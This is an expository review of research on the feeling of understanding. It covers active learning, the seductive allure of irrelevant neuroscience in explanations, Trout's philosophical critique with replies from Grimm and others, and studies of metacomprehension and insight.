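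A similar experiment with medical students had a different result. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024) randomly divided 146 second-year students at Baylor College of Medicine into two groups, which swapped between a lecture and an active session over two days of lessons on high blood pressure and reading electrocardiograms. Students scored 0.27 SD higher after the active session, and their feeling of learning was also higher, by 0.56 SD. The researchers had adapted their questions from the Harvard study, so a different questionnaire is unlikely to explain why the feeling of learning rose here and fell there.

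The active session at Baylor was probably less of a struggle than the one at Harvard. Baylor teams had a minute or two to discuss each multiple-choice question about a patient, whereas the Harvard students had to solve physics problems. The Baylor students had also done team-based learning in their first year. So active classes don't always make students feel they are learning less.

Even at Baylor, students' feeling of learning was a poor indicator of who had benefited. Students with first-year grades in the upper half felt they had learned 0.48 SD more in the active session, but their test scores were only 0.05 SD higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Students in the lower half got nearly all the benefit, yet their feeling of learning did not rise significantly more than that of the upper half.

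### A task after a video

Teachers can also keep an easy explanation and add the effort afterwards. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer (2025), in *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding*, tried this with trainee primary school teachers at a German university. All of them watched a seven-and-a-half-minute video about energy, in the style of a YouTube explainer, then rated statements such as "I understood, what energy means in physics" from 1 to 5. In the first study, 88 of them then spent 30 minutes applying the video's four principles to new examples, such as a car driving uphill, and rated their understanding again. The other 96 had no task. Everyone took a 20-question test with examples not in the video.

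Felt understanding averaged 3.60 after the video and 3.30 after the task, a drop of 0.69 SD. Test scores were 49 percent with the task and 50 percent without it, so the task made people less confident without improving their actual understanding. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer consider the lower ratings more realistic because everyone's knowledge was fairly poor. They also point out that ratings and test scores correlated at 0.36 in the group with the task and 0.21 in the other, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, but with groups of this size that difference could easily be chance.

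The task may not have caused all of the drop. Meyers and colleagues found that people's ratings fell even after they had only copied out a text, and here the group without a task gave no second rating for comparison. The scale also changed slightly after the task, because questions about how easy the video was to understand no longer applied.

The second study helps with this problem because it included an easier task, in which people only had to repeat what the video had said. Their ratings fell from 3.70 to 3.53, while the ratings of people who applied the principles to new examples fell from 3.57 to 3.21. Both groups rated themselves twice, so the larger drop suggests that trying to use an explanation reveals gaps in people's understanding that repeating it does not.

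The researchers tested people again about a month later. Ratings correlated with test scores at 0.50 among those who had done either task, compared with 0.03 among those who had only watched the video. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer take this as evidence of a lasting benefit. But only 31 people from the task groups and 17 from the video-only group were left, and the video-only group had known less about energy from the start. That group's average rating had also fallen to 2.49, lower than in either task group, so people can lose confidence in an explanation without doing a task.

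### Making explanations harder

If ease can mislead people, making explanations harder to follow might help them learn. Diemand-Yauman and colleagues reported in 2011 that students learned more from text in a hard-to-read font. One explanation was that such fonts make people think more carefully.

Later research has given little support to the idea that making material harder to process improves learning. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, a review of research on how doctors assess themselves, notes that several teams dispute the benefits. In their second online experiment, Witherby and Carpenter faded the slides for half the students, leaving the text less clear but still readable. Those students scored about 54 percent on the test, compared with 57 percent for those who saw clear slides, a difference that was not statistically significant. It is also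 doubtful that difficulty helps by making learners put in more effort. In an experiment reported in *The Influence of Signaling on the Disfluency Effect in Multimedia Learning*, a harder-to-process version of a lesson had no overall effect on the effort learners reported. The halting lecturer's students never scored significantly higher than the fluent lecturer's, which is further evidence against the idea.

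Other kinds of difficulty do help. The Psychonomic Society's *Avoiding illusions of learning* recommends that students test themselves and spread their studying over time. Both feel harder than rereading, but they improve memory and give students a better idea of what they know.

In an experiment by Kornell and Bjork (2008), people studied six paintings by each of twelve artists. They saw some artists' paintings one after another and the other artists' paintings mixed together. They then took a transfer test, in which they had to say who had painted pictures they had not seen before. They scored about one standard deviation higher on the artists whose paintings had been mixed. Yet even after the test, participants believed they had learned more from seeing each artist's paintings together, according to Carpenter and colleagues.

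Effort probably helps when it practises what the learner will have to do later. Someone reading faded type works at making out the letters, which the test doesn't require. Someone who looks at a mixed series of paintings has to notice what distinguishes one artist from another, as she will when she has to identify the artist of a new painting. A student who tries a physics problem before seeing the solution practises solving problems and finds out where she gets stuck. She still needs a clear solution afterwards, and in the Harvard experiment the active class received the same one as the lecture class.

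## Does irrelevant neuroscience make an explanation seem better?

Fluency depends mostly on presentation, but adding content that explains nothing can also raise an explanation's ratings. The best-studied example is neuroscience. In 2008, the psychologist Deena Weisberg and four colleagues reported that people without training in neuroscience found explanations of psychological findings more satisfying when they mentioned the brain, even though this added nothing to the reasoning. They called this the *seductive allure* of neuroscience explanations.

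### The original experiments

Weisberg and colleagues used 18 well-established psychological findings. One was the "curse of knowledge", which researchers discovered by showing people a list of facts that about half the population knows. People who knew a fact overestimated how many others knew it. For example, someone who knew that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut might guess that 80 percent of people know this.

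Each finding had a good explanation, which gave a reason for the finding, and a circular one, which only restated it. Each explanation had two versions, one with some neuroscience and one without. The table shows the four versions for the curse of knowledge, condensed from the text in Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*.

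| | Good explanation | Circular explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Without neuroscience** | People find it hard to step outside their own point of view, so they assume that others know what they know. | People make more errors about what others know than about what they know themselves. |
| **With neuroscience** | Scans link the curse to frontal-lobe circuits that play a part in self-knowledge. People find it hard to step outside their own point of view, so they assume that others know what they know. | Scans link the curse to frontal-lobe circuits that play a part in self-knowledge. People make more errors about what others know than about what they know themselves. |

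A reader can use the good explanation to infer, for instance, that someone who learned about Hartford only this morning may already overestimate how many people know it. The circular explanation doesn't support inferences like this. The sentence about the frontal lobe doesn't improve either explanation, because it identifies where something happens but not why. In *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor (2018) call such additions irrelevant mainly because they restate the description in the language of neuroscience.

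Eighty-one novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts rated how satisfying the explanations were, from −3 to +3. Each novice and expert saw only explanations with neuroscience or only explanations without it, while the students saw both. According to Väth and colleagues, neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of the circular explanations but not the experts' ratings. The experts found good explanations less satisfying with the neuroscience than without it.

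The neuroscience made circular explanations look less bad, but all three groups, including novices, still rated good explanations higher. Summaries of the effect easily leave out that preference. Väth and colleagues quote averages from the original study of 0.88 for good explanations and −0.28 for circular ones, a gap of more than a point. Discover's *Critiquing a Classic* puts the effect of the neuroscience at about one point and notes that every average lay between −1 and +1.

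Discover also points out that the three groups may have differed in more than their knowledge of neuroscience. Another weakness is the wording. In the original materials, the circular explanation without neuroscience said that the curse happens *because* people make more mistakes about others' knowledge, which is plainly circular. The version with neuroscience used "because" to introduce the frontal lobe and put the restatement in a separate sentence. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, suggest that this separation may have hidden the circularity, in which case almost any interruption would have had the same effect.

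### Replications with text

Fernandez-Duque and colleagues corrected this by putting the extra sentence at the end and leaving the explanation itself unchanged. They ran four experiments with 385 American college students, who each rated all 18 findings. The instructions said that the findings were solid but that some explanations were more logically sound than others. The researchers compared adding a neuroscience sentence with adding nothing, adding a social science sentence (for example, about people raised in interdependent societies) and adding a sentence from another natural science (for example, about changes to DNA). The table shows the differences in average rating on a seven-point scale.

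| Experiment | Good over circular | Neuroscience over no extra sentence | Neuroscience over social science | Neuroscience over other natural science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.88 | not tested | not tested |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.31 | not tested |
| 3 | 0.79 | not tested | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.54 | not tested | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings in every comparison, so the wording of the original materials can't fully account for the effect. The increase was about as large for good explanations as for circular ones, whereas Weisberg and colleagues had found an effect only for circular ones. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues could not explain the discrepancy.

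Neuroscience can make a worse explanation score higher than a better one that lacks it. In the first experiment, the sentence about the brain raised ratings by more than the difference between a good and a circular explanation, so a circular explanation with neuroscience would have scored slightly higher, on average, than a good one without it. In the second experiment, the good one would still have scored higher.

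*Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, a follow-up by Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), includes a more direct test, in which people chose between a good explanation and a bad one. They generally chose the good one, except when only the bad one contained neuroscience.

Being good at logic did little to reduce the effect of irrelevant neuroscience. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues had students judge syllogisms and answer trick questions, such as how much a ball costs if a bat and ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. In three of the four experiments, students who did well on at least one of these tests were better at telling good explanations from circular ones, but neuroscience impressed them almost as much as it did other students. We would expect this if spotting a circular argument takes logic, while spotting irrelevant neuroscience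 takes some knowledge of neuroscience.

### Expertise

The most recent evidence on expertise comes from Väth and colleagues. From 2008 on, one of them tried to demonstrate the effect in a lecture on good scientific practice at the University of Göttingen, using explanations of the curse of knowledge. Each of the 887 students who took part received one of the four versions on a slip of paper and rated it from −2 to +2. The demonstration did not work as planned. The good explanation scored 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it, while the circular one scored −0.04 without it and 0.07 with it.

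These students studied biology and biochemistry, so they may have known enough to be wary of a vague reference to the frontal lobe, and they saw only one of the 18 findings. The results also varied a lot from year to year and stabilized only after about 400 students had taken part, which is a reason to be cautious about the original study, whose middle group had 22 people.

The researchers then ran a preregistered online study with all 18 findings. They had hoped for 1,000 participants but got usable ratings from 430, ranging from people without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. Most rated four explanations, one of each kind. Good explanations averaged 0.89 and circular ones 0.20 on the original seven-point scale.

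People with little expertise rated explanations higher when they included irrelevant neuroscience, and this effect shrank as expertise grew. In the researchers' statistical model, the effect reaches zero somewhere between a degree in natural science and a doctorate in neuroscience, and is negative beyond that. As in the experiments by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, the effect did not differ reliably between good and circular explanations.

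Expertise did not clearly help people tell good explanations from circular ones. Some academics with years of experience rated a circular explanation two or three out of three. Ratings also varied about as much between findings as between good and circular explanations, so a study using only a few findings could easily reach a different answer.

### Brain images

The separate claim that pictures of the brain are persuasive has held up much less well. It comes from *Seeing is believing* (McCabe and Castel, 2008), which reported three experiments with American undergraduates.

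In the first experiment, 156 students read three invented news articles with faulty reasoning. The reasoning in one was that watching television improves mathematical ability because both television and arithmetic activate the temporal lobe. Each student saw one article with a brain image, one with a bar graph and one with no picture, and rated on a four-point scale whether the scientific reasoning made sense. Ratings were highest with the brain image, although it added no information to the text.

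The second experiment compared the brain image with an equally colourful map of brain activity that looks less like a brain. The brain image did better, but the difference was statistically significant at the usual threshold only in a one-sided test. In the third, McCabe and Castel used a real BBC article about detecting lies with brain scans. Students who saw it with a brain image agreed more with its conclusion, by 0.4 SD, the largest effect of the three experiments.

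Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, tried to build on this third experiment and had trouble reproducing it. They repeated it ten times with a total of 1,971 people. When they combined their results with the original data, the image raised agreement by 0.07 points on a four-point scale (95 percent confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with 0.26 points in the original experiment. Hook and Farah also found that a brain image made little difference when they paired accounts of fictional brain research with either an image or a bar chart, according to Fernandez-Duque and colleagues. Farah and Hook then reviewed the evidence in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"* (2013) and found little support for the power of brain images.

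Michael and colleagues also repeated the experiment with written neuroscience five times, using circular explanations, to check whether the public had grown sceptical of neuroscience since 2008. Across these repeats and the original experiment, the text raised satisfaction by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.57, so people were evidently still responding to it.

The image may have had little effect because the BBC article was already about brain scans, so readers didn't need a picture of a brain to know what kind of explanation they were reading. The first experiment by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues fits this account, since adding a brain image to the neuroscience sentence raised ratings by only another 0.05 points. They did not test an image without the sentence, so a picture might still raise ratings of an explanation that doesn't otherwise mention the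 brain.

### The size of the effect

Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin, who pooled 60 experiments from 28 publications, with 13,088 observations from non-experts. The average effect was 0.25 SD, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.31.

The results varied much more than chance would produce. Bennett and McLaughlin estimate that the true effect in a new experiment could lie anywhere from −0.22 to 0.72 SD. Leaving out eight outlying experiments lowered the average to 0.20 SD. They also saw signs that small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished, which would make the published average too high.

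Some of the variation comes from how the experiments were designed. Without the outliers, the effect was 0.28 SD when the same people saw material with and without neuroscience, and 0.18 SD when different people saw each version. In an experiment by Schweitzer and colleagues, a brain image raised ratings by half an SD when readers had already seen a version without it, but did not raise them when the image came first. People seldom see the same explanation twice outside the laboratory, but they do sometimes choose between competing explanations, and an experiment that shows them both versions comes closer to that situation.

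The effect was stronger for text than for images, and it also depended on what people were asked to rate. When different people saw the two versions, neuroscience raised ratings of satisfaction, quality or the reader's own understanding by 0.28 SD, but agreement with the conclusion by only 0.09 SD. Bennett and McLaughlin noticed this difference after looking at the data, so it needs confirmation. Experiments with mock juries gave mixed results. They are also hard to interpret, because evidence of brain damage may be relevant to how responsible a defendant was.

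Few of these experiments measured actual understanding. Bennett and McLaughlin describe one that did, by Rhodes and colleagues, in which people read about a flawed study. Adding neuroscience raised readers' ratings of their own understanding by 0.94 SD, several times the average effect, but did not make them better at finding the flaw. In an experiment by Ikeda and colleagues, brain images raised people's ratings of how well they had understood a text but did not improve their measured understanding.

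### Length and prestige

Explanations with neuroscience are often longer, and people tend to prefer longer explanations. The Psychologist criticises a study of articles about education because the versions with more neuroscience also had more text and pictures. But length does not fully explain the effect. In the first study of *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure*, with 322 people, length and neuroscience independently raised ratings. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues likewise found that explanations with added neuroscience were rated higher than those with social science sentences of similar length, which were rated barely higher than explanations with nothing added.

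People may also be impressed by neuroscience because it is a prestigious science. If so, other prestigious sciences should have a similar effect. The students in the second, third and fourth experiments by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues rated nine disciplines for rigour, prestige and the gap between experts and the public. They put neuroscience first, closely followed by the other natural sciences, with the social sciences well behind. Yet sentences from genetics, physics and other natural sciences scored only 0.20 points higher than social science sentences in the third experiment, and slightly lower in the fourth. Neuroscience sentences scored higher than those from the other natural sciences in both experiments.

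Another group of 39 students read the extra sentences in isolation. They rated the natural science sentences at least as likely as the neuroscience ones to appear in a textbook or academic publication, so the natural science sentences were not simply worse. Prestige may still contribute something, but it doesn't explain why neuroscience did so much better than genetics. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues think this is because people regard the brain as the engine of the mind, and therefore as the right place to look for an explanation of anything mental. In *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure*, plain references to the brain worked as well as technical ones, so the effect doesn't require jargon.

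### A more basic science

The appeal of irrelevant neuroscience may be one case of a wider preference for *reductive* explanations, which explain a thing by its smaller parts or by more fundamental processes. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor tested this in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, with 259 people and findings from six fields. They ordered the fields from top to bottom as social science, psychology, neuroscience, biology, chemistry and physics. Half of the participants read explanations that stayed within one field. The other half read explanations that included irrelevant information from the field below or, for physics, about smaller particles and more basic forces.

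One of the biological findings was that male anole lizards, which bob their heads to attract females, also do so when they meet another male. The good explanation was that males defend their territory and bob their heads as a sign of aggression. The bad explanation was that the males are looking for mates and head-bobbing is common in the mating season. The reductive versions of both added that aggression is associated with higher levels of testosterone and other hormones.

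Reductive explanations averaged 1.26 on a scale from −3 to +3, and the others averaged 1.04. The difference was largest in psychology, the only field where it was statistically significant on its own. It was smaller and uncertain in physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience. In social science it was reversed, with explanations averaging 0.90 with added psychology and 1.13 without. The quality of the explanation made a much larger difference, with good explanations averaging 1.76 and bad ones 0.53.

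Neuroscience is the field directly below psychology, so a preference for the next field down could explain why neuroscience did better than genetics in the experiments by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues. But that preference does not explain why psychology made social science explanations worse. Prestige does not explain it either, because the participants thought more highly of psychology than of the social sciences. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that people dislike explanations at the level of persons, which would help neuroscience in particular.

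The wider preference may not exist. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, ran three preregistered online experiments with materials similar or identical to the originals and could not reproduce it. They suggest that the effect is weaker than researchers had thought and may be changing over time. Bennett and McLaughlin had looked for a decline in the effect of neuroscience since 2008 and found only a slight one that could easily be chance. For now, the evidence that neuroscience makes explanations of psychology more appealing is considerably better than the evidence that more basic sciences make explanations more appealing in general.

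### Assuming that a detail is relevant

The higher ratings, which the accounts so far treat as a bias, may also come from a sensible habit. In conversation, people usually mention things because they matter, and listeners rely on this, as the philosopher Paul Grice argued. A reader who learns that the frontal lobe is involved in the curse of knowledge may assume that the writer had a reason to mention it, and if she knows no neuroscience, she can't check whether it's relevant.

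This would explain why experts are not impressed, since they can see that the detail adds nothing. It would also explain why neuroscience impresses readers more than genetics or social science, because the brain is more obviously connected with what people think they know. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues allow that relevance can be a legitimate part of an argument's quality. One difficulty is that the effect appeared even though their instructions warned students that some explanations were less sound than others. But the warning was about faulty reasoning and gave students no reason to suspect that a true sentence was padding. A better test would be to tell some readers in advance that certain sentences add nothing. If the effect comes from trust in the writer, it should shrink or disappear for them.

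On this account, the rater may be rational. If, in the books and articles she usually reads, writers who can name the brain areas involved tend to know their subject, then neuroscience is evidence that an explanation is good, and it is reasonable for her to rate the explanation slightly higher. This reasoning fails in the laboratory because the experimenters added the same neuroscience to both good and bad explanations.

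This defence has limits. Trust in the writer is a poor excuse for giving a circular explanation full marks, because a reader doesn't need any neuroscience to notice that an explanation of the curse of knowledge merely restates it. Nor does trust do much to excuse the readers studied by Rhodes and colleagues, who rated their *own understanding* much higher. Someone who trusts a writer may reasonably conclude that the frontal lobe matters to the curse of knowledge, but she still doesn't know how it matters and has no reason to think she understands the curse any better.

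## Is the sense of understanding good evidence of understanding?

People can feel that they understand how a zipper works when they can't explain it, or that they understand a psychological finding merely because someone mentioned the frontal lobe when describing it. Felt understanding can clearly be wrong, but it may still be useful evidence, since evidence can be useful without always being right. The philosopher J. D. Trout thinks the feeling deserves no weight. Other philosophers have disputed parts of his argument, and psychologists have measured how often the feeling is right.

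### Trout's argument

In his 2002 paper, Trout argues roughly as follows:

1. Scientists and laypeople treat the feeling of understanding as a cue that an explanation is correct.
2. Two common biases, overconfidence and hindsight, routinely produce the feeling.
3. The history of science is full of false explanations that people found satisfying.
4. The feeling is therefore no reason to think that an explanation is correct.

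Trout supports the first step by describing how people stop looking for another explanation once one "feels right". The philosopher Charles Peirce compared this moment to a key turning in a lock. Some psychologists define an everyday explanation partly by the feeling of understanding it gives.

Trout's evidence for overconfidence includes a 1977 experiment in which people named the most frequent cause of death in the United States and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they should have been right 99 percent of the time but were right only 73 percent. Even at odds of 10,000 to 1 or more, they were right only 85 to 90 percent of the time.

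Trout's evidence for hindsight bias comes from people who estimated, before President Nixon's 1972 trip to China and the Soviet Union, how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Mao. When they tried to recall their estimates three to six months later, 84 percent remembered them as more accurate than they had been. He thinks that anyone who constructs an explanation is in a similar position, because she already knows how things turned out. He suggests tricking a colleague who finds every psychological result obvious by telling her that people are more likely to help someone in need when more bystanders are present. She will explain why this had to be so, although the research found the opposite.

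One of Trout's historical cases is Ptolemy, who worked in Alexandria in the second century and placed the Earth at the centre of the universe. Ptolemy argued that if the Earth were anywhere else, the regular lengthening and shortening of the days would break down. He also thought it idle to ask why heavy things move towards the centre, since the Earth was clearly there and heavy things clearly fell towards it. His observations were accurate, but an Earth spinning on a tilted axis while orbiting the Sun has the same pattern of daylight, and the question he dismissed later led to a theory of gravity. Trout blames both biases for Ptolemy's mistake. Everything fitted what he already believed, so he saw no need to take the alternatives seriously.

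Copernicus, who was right that the Earth moves, wrote that the mind shudders at two alternatives to his view. Trout calls this an interesting personal report with no bearing on whether the Earth moves. He grants that the sense of understanding sometimes accompanies sound explanations. Darwin found natural selection satisfying, and the physicist Jean Perrin was almost certain that molecules exist, because very different methods of measurement had produced matching numbers.

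### The exchange with de Regt

Henk de Regt replied to Trout in *Making sense of understanding* (2004). He read Trout as denouncing understanding itself as irrelevant to knowledge, or even dangerous, and defended a pragmatic conception of understanding on which it does matter. Trout answered in *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation* (2005) that de Regt had misread him by ignoring his distinction between genuine and counterfeit understanding.

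Trout also sets out conditions for genuine understanding, none of which includes a feeling. Newman (2012) quotes them in *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding*: the belief must be at least approximately true, the person must have enough relevant background knowledge, and a reliable process must have produced the belief.

Newman objects that these conditions describe knowledge and leave out understanding. A beginner could memorise the law of refraction, some facts about raindrops and the conclusion that a rainbow appears, and still not see why the law and the facts lead to that conclusion. De Regt makes a similar point about aeroplanes, saying that people who know the relevant principle of physics must also be able to construct the explanation from it. Newman finds this too demanding, because someone may follow an explanation of lift without being able to derive anything herself.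 Asking what would happen with larger raindrops or a slower plane would help distinguish her from someone who has only memorised the words.

Trout and de Regt largely agree that the feeling of understanding is not good evidence of understanding. De Regt, Leonelli and Eigner (2009), in *Focusing on Scientific Understanding*, quote de Regt's view that the experience of understanding "has no epistemic function", meaning that it does not help us find out what is true. Trout (2007), in *The psychology of scientific explanation*, says that people mistake the feeling for a cue of genuine understanding. De Regt and colleagues name Peter Lipton and Stephen Grimm among the philosophers who think the feeling does have value as evidence.

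### Fallible evidence

Trout says that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation. Hempel and Paul Oppenheim said the same in 1948 about the feeling of familiarity that some explanations give. They are right, but the feeling can still be useful evidence, just as smoke is useful evidence of fire even though either can occur without the other. The feeling is evidence if it accompanies correct explanations more often than incorrect ones, and even imprecise evidence can be good enough for some decisions.

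Trout accepts this standard. He says that the feeling must at least correlate positively with accurate explanations to count in their favour, and he denies that it does. But his own figures on overconfidence are evidence that it does. People who gave odds of 100 to 1 were right 73 percent of the time, and those who gave much longer odds were right at least 85 percent of the time. They were terribly calibrated, but their confidence still helped to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

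The figures also concern a question of fact, not an explanation. Ylikoski criticises Trout for citing no studies of how people judge explanations, and notes that other researchers have disputed whether people have a general bias towards overconfidence. He prefers Keil's experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth, which don't depend on such a bias but are also mainly about calibration.

The historical cases have a different weakness, which is that they include only false explanations that felt right. To judge how reliable the feeling is, we would also need to know how many false explanations felt wrong. Historians have little record of those, because people tend not to publish ideas they find unconvincing.

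The first step of Trout's argument is fairly plausible for laypeople, but less so for scientists. Trout himself thinks that a scientist who accepts an explanation is more likely to be deferring to outside experts or a textbook than relying on a feeling that everything fits. Ylikoski suspects that scientists choose which theories to work on mostly for practical reasons, such as whether they have the skills and equipment to solve the problems involved.

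### Grimm on reliability

Grimm (2005), in *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal*, objects that Trout judges the sense of understanding by unrepresentative cases. Ptolemy was wrong about the heavens, but he presumably had countless satisfying explanations that were correct, such as that the fire would not catch because the wood was wet, or that the horse was limping because it had fallen. We don't call a thermometer unreliable because it would fail on the surface of the Sun. Grimm argues that we should likewise judge people's ability to grasp causes in the conditions where they normally use it.

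He supports this with experiments. In one series, young children saw a machine that lit up and played music when someone put certain objects in it. Even two-year-olds quickly worked out which objects turned it on. In another, adults had to discover which of three imaginary aliens was reading the others' minds. They did well just by watching how the aliens' thoughts changed together, and much better when they could change the thoughts themselves.

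Grimm concludes that the ability is only *conditionally* reliable, because its reliability depends on how people use it and on what they already believe. In one of his examples, Lisa follows 100 people with colds who take a new remedy. All of them recover within a week, and she concludes that the remedy worked. She has been careless, because people who took nothing would have recovered just as quickly.

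False beliefs can mislead even careful people. Grimm imagines a rigorous study in which patients recover after nuns thousands of miles away pray for them, while patients nobody prayed for do not. To an atheist, the idea that the prayers worked will not feel right, and he will assume that something was wrong with the study. A believer may come to accept it. One of them is mistaken about God, and his sense of what makes a good explanation will mislead him in many other cases, though it will feel no different to him than if it were reliable.

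Grimm's experiments were designed to measure how well people identify causes, so they don't directly test whether the feeling of understanding separates good explanations from bad ones. Someone who is nearly always right about why a horse is limping will nearly always be right when she feels she understands, even if she feels the same when she is wrong.

A made-up example shows why a track record is not enough. Suppose nine out of ten explanations people think of are correct in one field, but only one in ten is correct in another. The table shows what percentage of the explanations that feel right would be correct.

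| How often the feeling occurs | Easy field: 90% of all explanations correct | Hard field: 10% of all explanations correct |
|---|---|---|
| With 80% of correct and 40% of incorrect explanations | 95% | 18% |
| With 80% of correct and 80% of incorrect explanations | 90% | 10% |

In the top row, the feeling doubles the odds that an explanation is correct in both fields, but most satisfying explanations in the hard field are still false, as Trout would expect. In the bottom row, the feeling is no evidence that an explanation is correct, yet satisfying explanations in the easy field are still very often correct. So neither Trout's list of failures nor Grimm's list of everyday successes is enough to show whether the feeling is informative.

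Trout also has an argument that doesn't depend on the list. He asks what the feeling adds if it is a good guide only when people already have a good theory. The prayer example strengthens this worry, since neither man can tell by introspection whether his background beliefs are good. But people can find out how often they have been right about a subject without first working out which theory of it is true. A mechanic may know, for example, that her hunches are usually right about engines but not about electronics.

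### Scientists' illusions

Ylikoski thinks that scientists probably overestimate the depth of their understanding too, and that their circumstances make the problem worse. Participants in Keil's experiments could compare their explanations of a device with an expert's, but scientists working on an open question have no correct answer to check theirs against. Journals give detailed instructions for presenting data and methods, but none for presenting explanations. Much of what scientists claim to understand also depends on colleagues in other specialties, and a scientist's own feeling of understanding doesn't show whether those colleagues understand their subjects.

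Ylikoski also lists ways the mistake may arise. Scientists may think they understand something because it is familiar and has never puzzled them. They may mistake a fact about an event's history for an explanation of the event. An economist who has spent years mastering a difficult mathematical model may confuse understanding the model with understanding the economy. Confidence that a theory is true may make it seem to explain more than it does. Ylikoski calls all of these hypotheses because he had found little research on scientists themselves.

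His remedy is to rely less on private judgment and more on explanations that others can examine. For example, scientists could state exactly what contrast they are trying to explain, or write the explanation as a deductive argument, which forces them to state their assumptions. This would also give them better feedback on their sense of understanding.

### Judging how well one has understood a text

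Psychologists have tested the sense of understanding most often with reading. In a typical experiment, people read several short texts, judge how well they understood each one and take a test on each. The correlation between a reader's judgments and her scores measures discrimination, because it depends on whether she did better on the texts she thought she understood better.

The average correlation between readers' sense of understanding and their test scores is near 0.2 in two meta-analyses, *How Accurately Can Learners Discriminate Their Comprehension of Texts?* by Prinz, Golke and Wittwer (2020) and *Mind the Gap Between Comprehension and Metacomprehension* by Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023). So a reader who feels that she understood one text better than another will be right roughly 55 to 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The tests in such experiments are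 often short, which adds noise and probably makes readers look somewhat less accurate than they are. Trout is therefore wrong that there is no positive correlation, at least for texts, but the feeling is weak evidence.

Ylikoski, citing a 1998 review, warned that readers' judgments of their own understanding are hard to improve, but some methods help. In *Summarizing Can Improve Metacomprehension Accuracy*, Thiede and Anderson (2003) found that readers judged their understanding of texts much more accurately if they first wrote summaries after a delay, but not if they wrote them immediately after reading. The delay helps because readers can no longer draw on their memory of the wording and have to rely on what they understood.

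Griffin, Wiley and Thiede (2008) found that readers also judged their own understanding more accurately if they explained the text to themselves as they read. In *Test Expectancy Affects Metacomprehension Accuracy*, Thiede, Wiley and Griffin (2011) led some readers to expect questions about details and others to expect questions that required inferences. Each group was better at predicting its performance on the kind of test it expected. Readers who are asked only whether they understood may be judging how much they will remember, which would make their judgments a poor guide to whether they can answer a "what if" question.

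### Flashes of insight

The feeling is better evidence in puzzles. One puzzle asks for a word that goes with *pine*, *crab* and *sauce*. Some people search through possibilities step by step, while others think of *apple* suddenly, with a feeling of "Aha!". In *Insight Solutions Are Correct More Often Than Analytic Solutions*, Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues (2016) asked people to solve four kinds of puzzle and report how they had reached each solution. In all four experiments, sudden solutions were correct more often on average than those worked out step by step.

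Salvi and colleagues think this is because an insight arrives only when the solution is complete, whereas someone working step by step can stop early and guess. Consistent with this, when people failed to solve a puzzle by insight they more often ran out of time, and when they failed by analysis they more often gave a wrong answer.

The feeling of understanding is more likely to be reliable for puzzles, because they have a definite answer that people can check at once. Anyone who thinks of *apple* can try it with all three words. Ptolemy had no such way to check his explanation of why heavy things fall.

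Experimenters can also produce the feeling artificially. In *The Dark Side of Eureka*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020) showed 300 people true and false statements, some with one word scrambled. A statement might say that "ithlium" is the lightest metal. People rated a statement as more likely to be true after solving an anagram in it, even if it was false. The effect was larger when they reported an "Aha!" moment. Unscrambling *lithium* gives no evidence about its weight, so people must have transferred the feeling from the puzzle to the claim.

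These results are compatible. The feeling of understanding can be good evidence that a solution is correct when it comes from solving the problem at hand, but people apparently can't always tell when it comes from something else.

### Satisfaction and learning

People find the solutions to insight puzzles for themselves, whereas Liquin and Lombrozo (2022), in *Motivated to Learn*, studied explanations more directly. They asked whether the explanations people find satisfying are the ones they learn from. In five studies, people were more satisfied with an explanation when they thought they had learned something useful from it. Satisfied people were also more curious about related questions, so a satisfying explanation did not simply end their interest in the subject, as Trout's account might suggest it would.

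Three of the studies also measured actual learning, with multiple-choice questions or by asking people to recall what they had read. The evidence that satisfaction was related to actual learning was only tenuous. People also preferred explanations with uninformative details from a more basic science because they thought they were learning more from them. In the last study, Liquin and Lombrozo found that perceived learning at least partly caused satisfaction. If that is right, satisfaction can be no better evidence of learning than people's own impression of how much they have learned. Recall and multiple-choice tests can miss the ability to apply an explanation to new cases, so the relationship might be different for transfer tests.

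### When the feeling is informative

The weight the feeling deserves depends on its source and on whether the person has had a chance to correct it. Trout mentions in a footnote that researchers have eliminated overconfidence by giving people repeated, rigorous, specially prepared feedback. He thinks this doesn't help defenders of the feeling, because scientists never go through such training. But some people get regular feedback in their ordinary work. A mechanic who thinks she knows why a car won't start soon finds out whether she was right. An admissions officer who is sure he can judge applicants from an interview never learns how the ones he rejected would have done, and according to Trout, unstructured interviews make such predictions worse.

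Relevant expertise helps because experts have fewer false background beliefs to mislead them and can tell when a detail is irrelevant, as the neuroscientists did with the frontal lobe. Expertise without feedback is less trustworthy. Trout cites evidence that physicists, economists and demographers are overconfident even about their own subjects.

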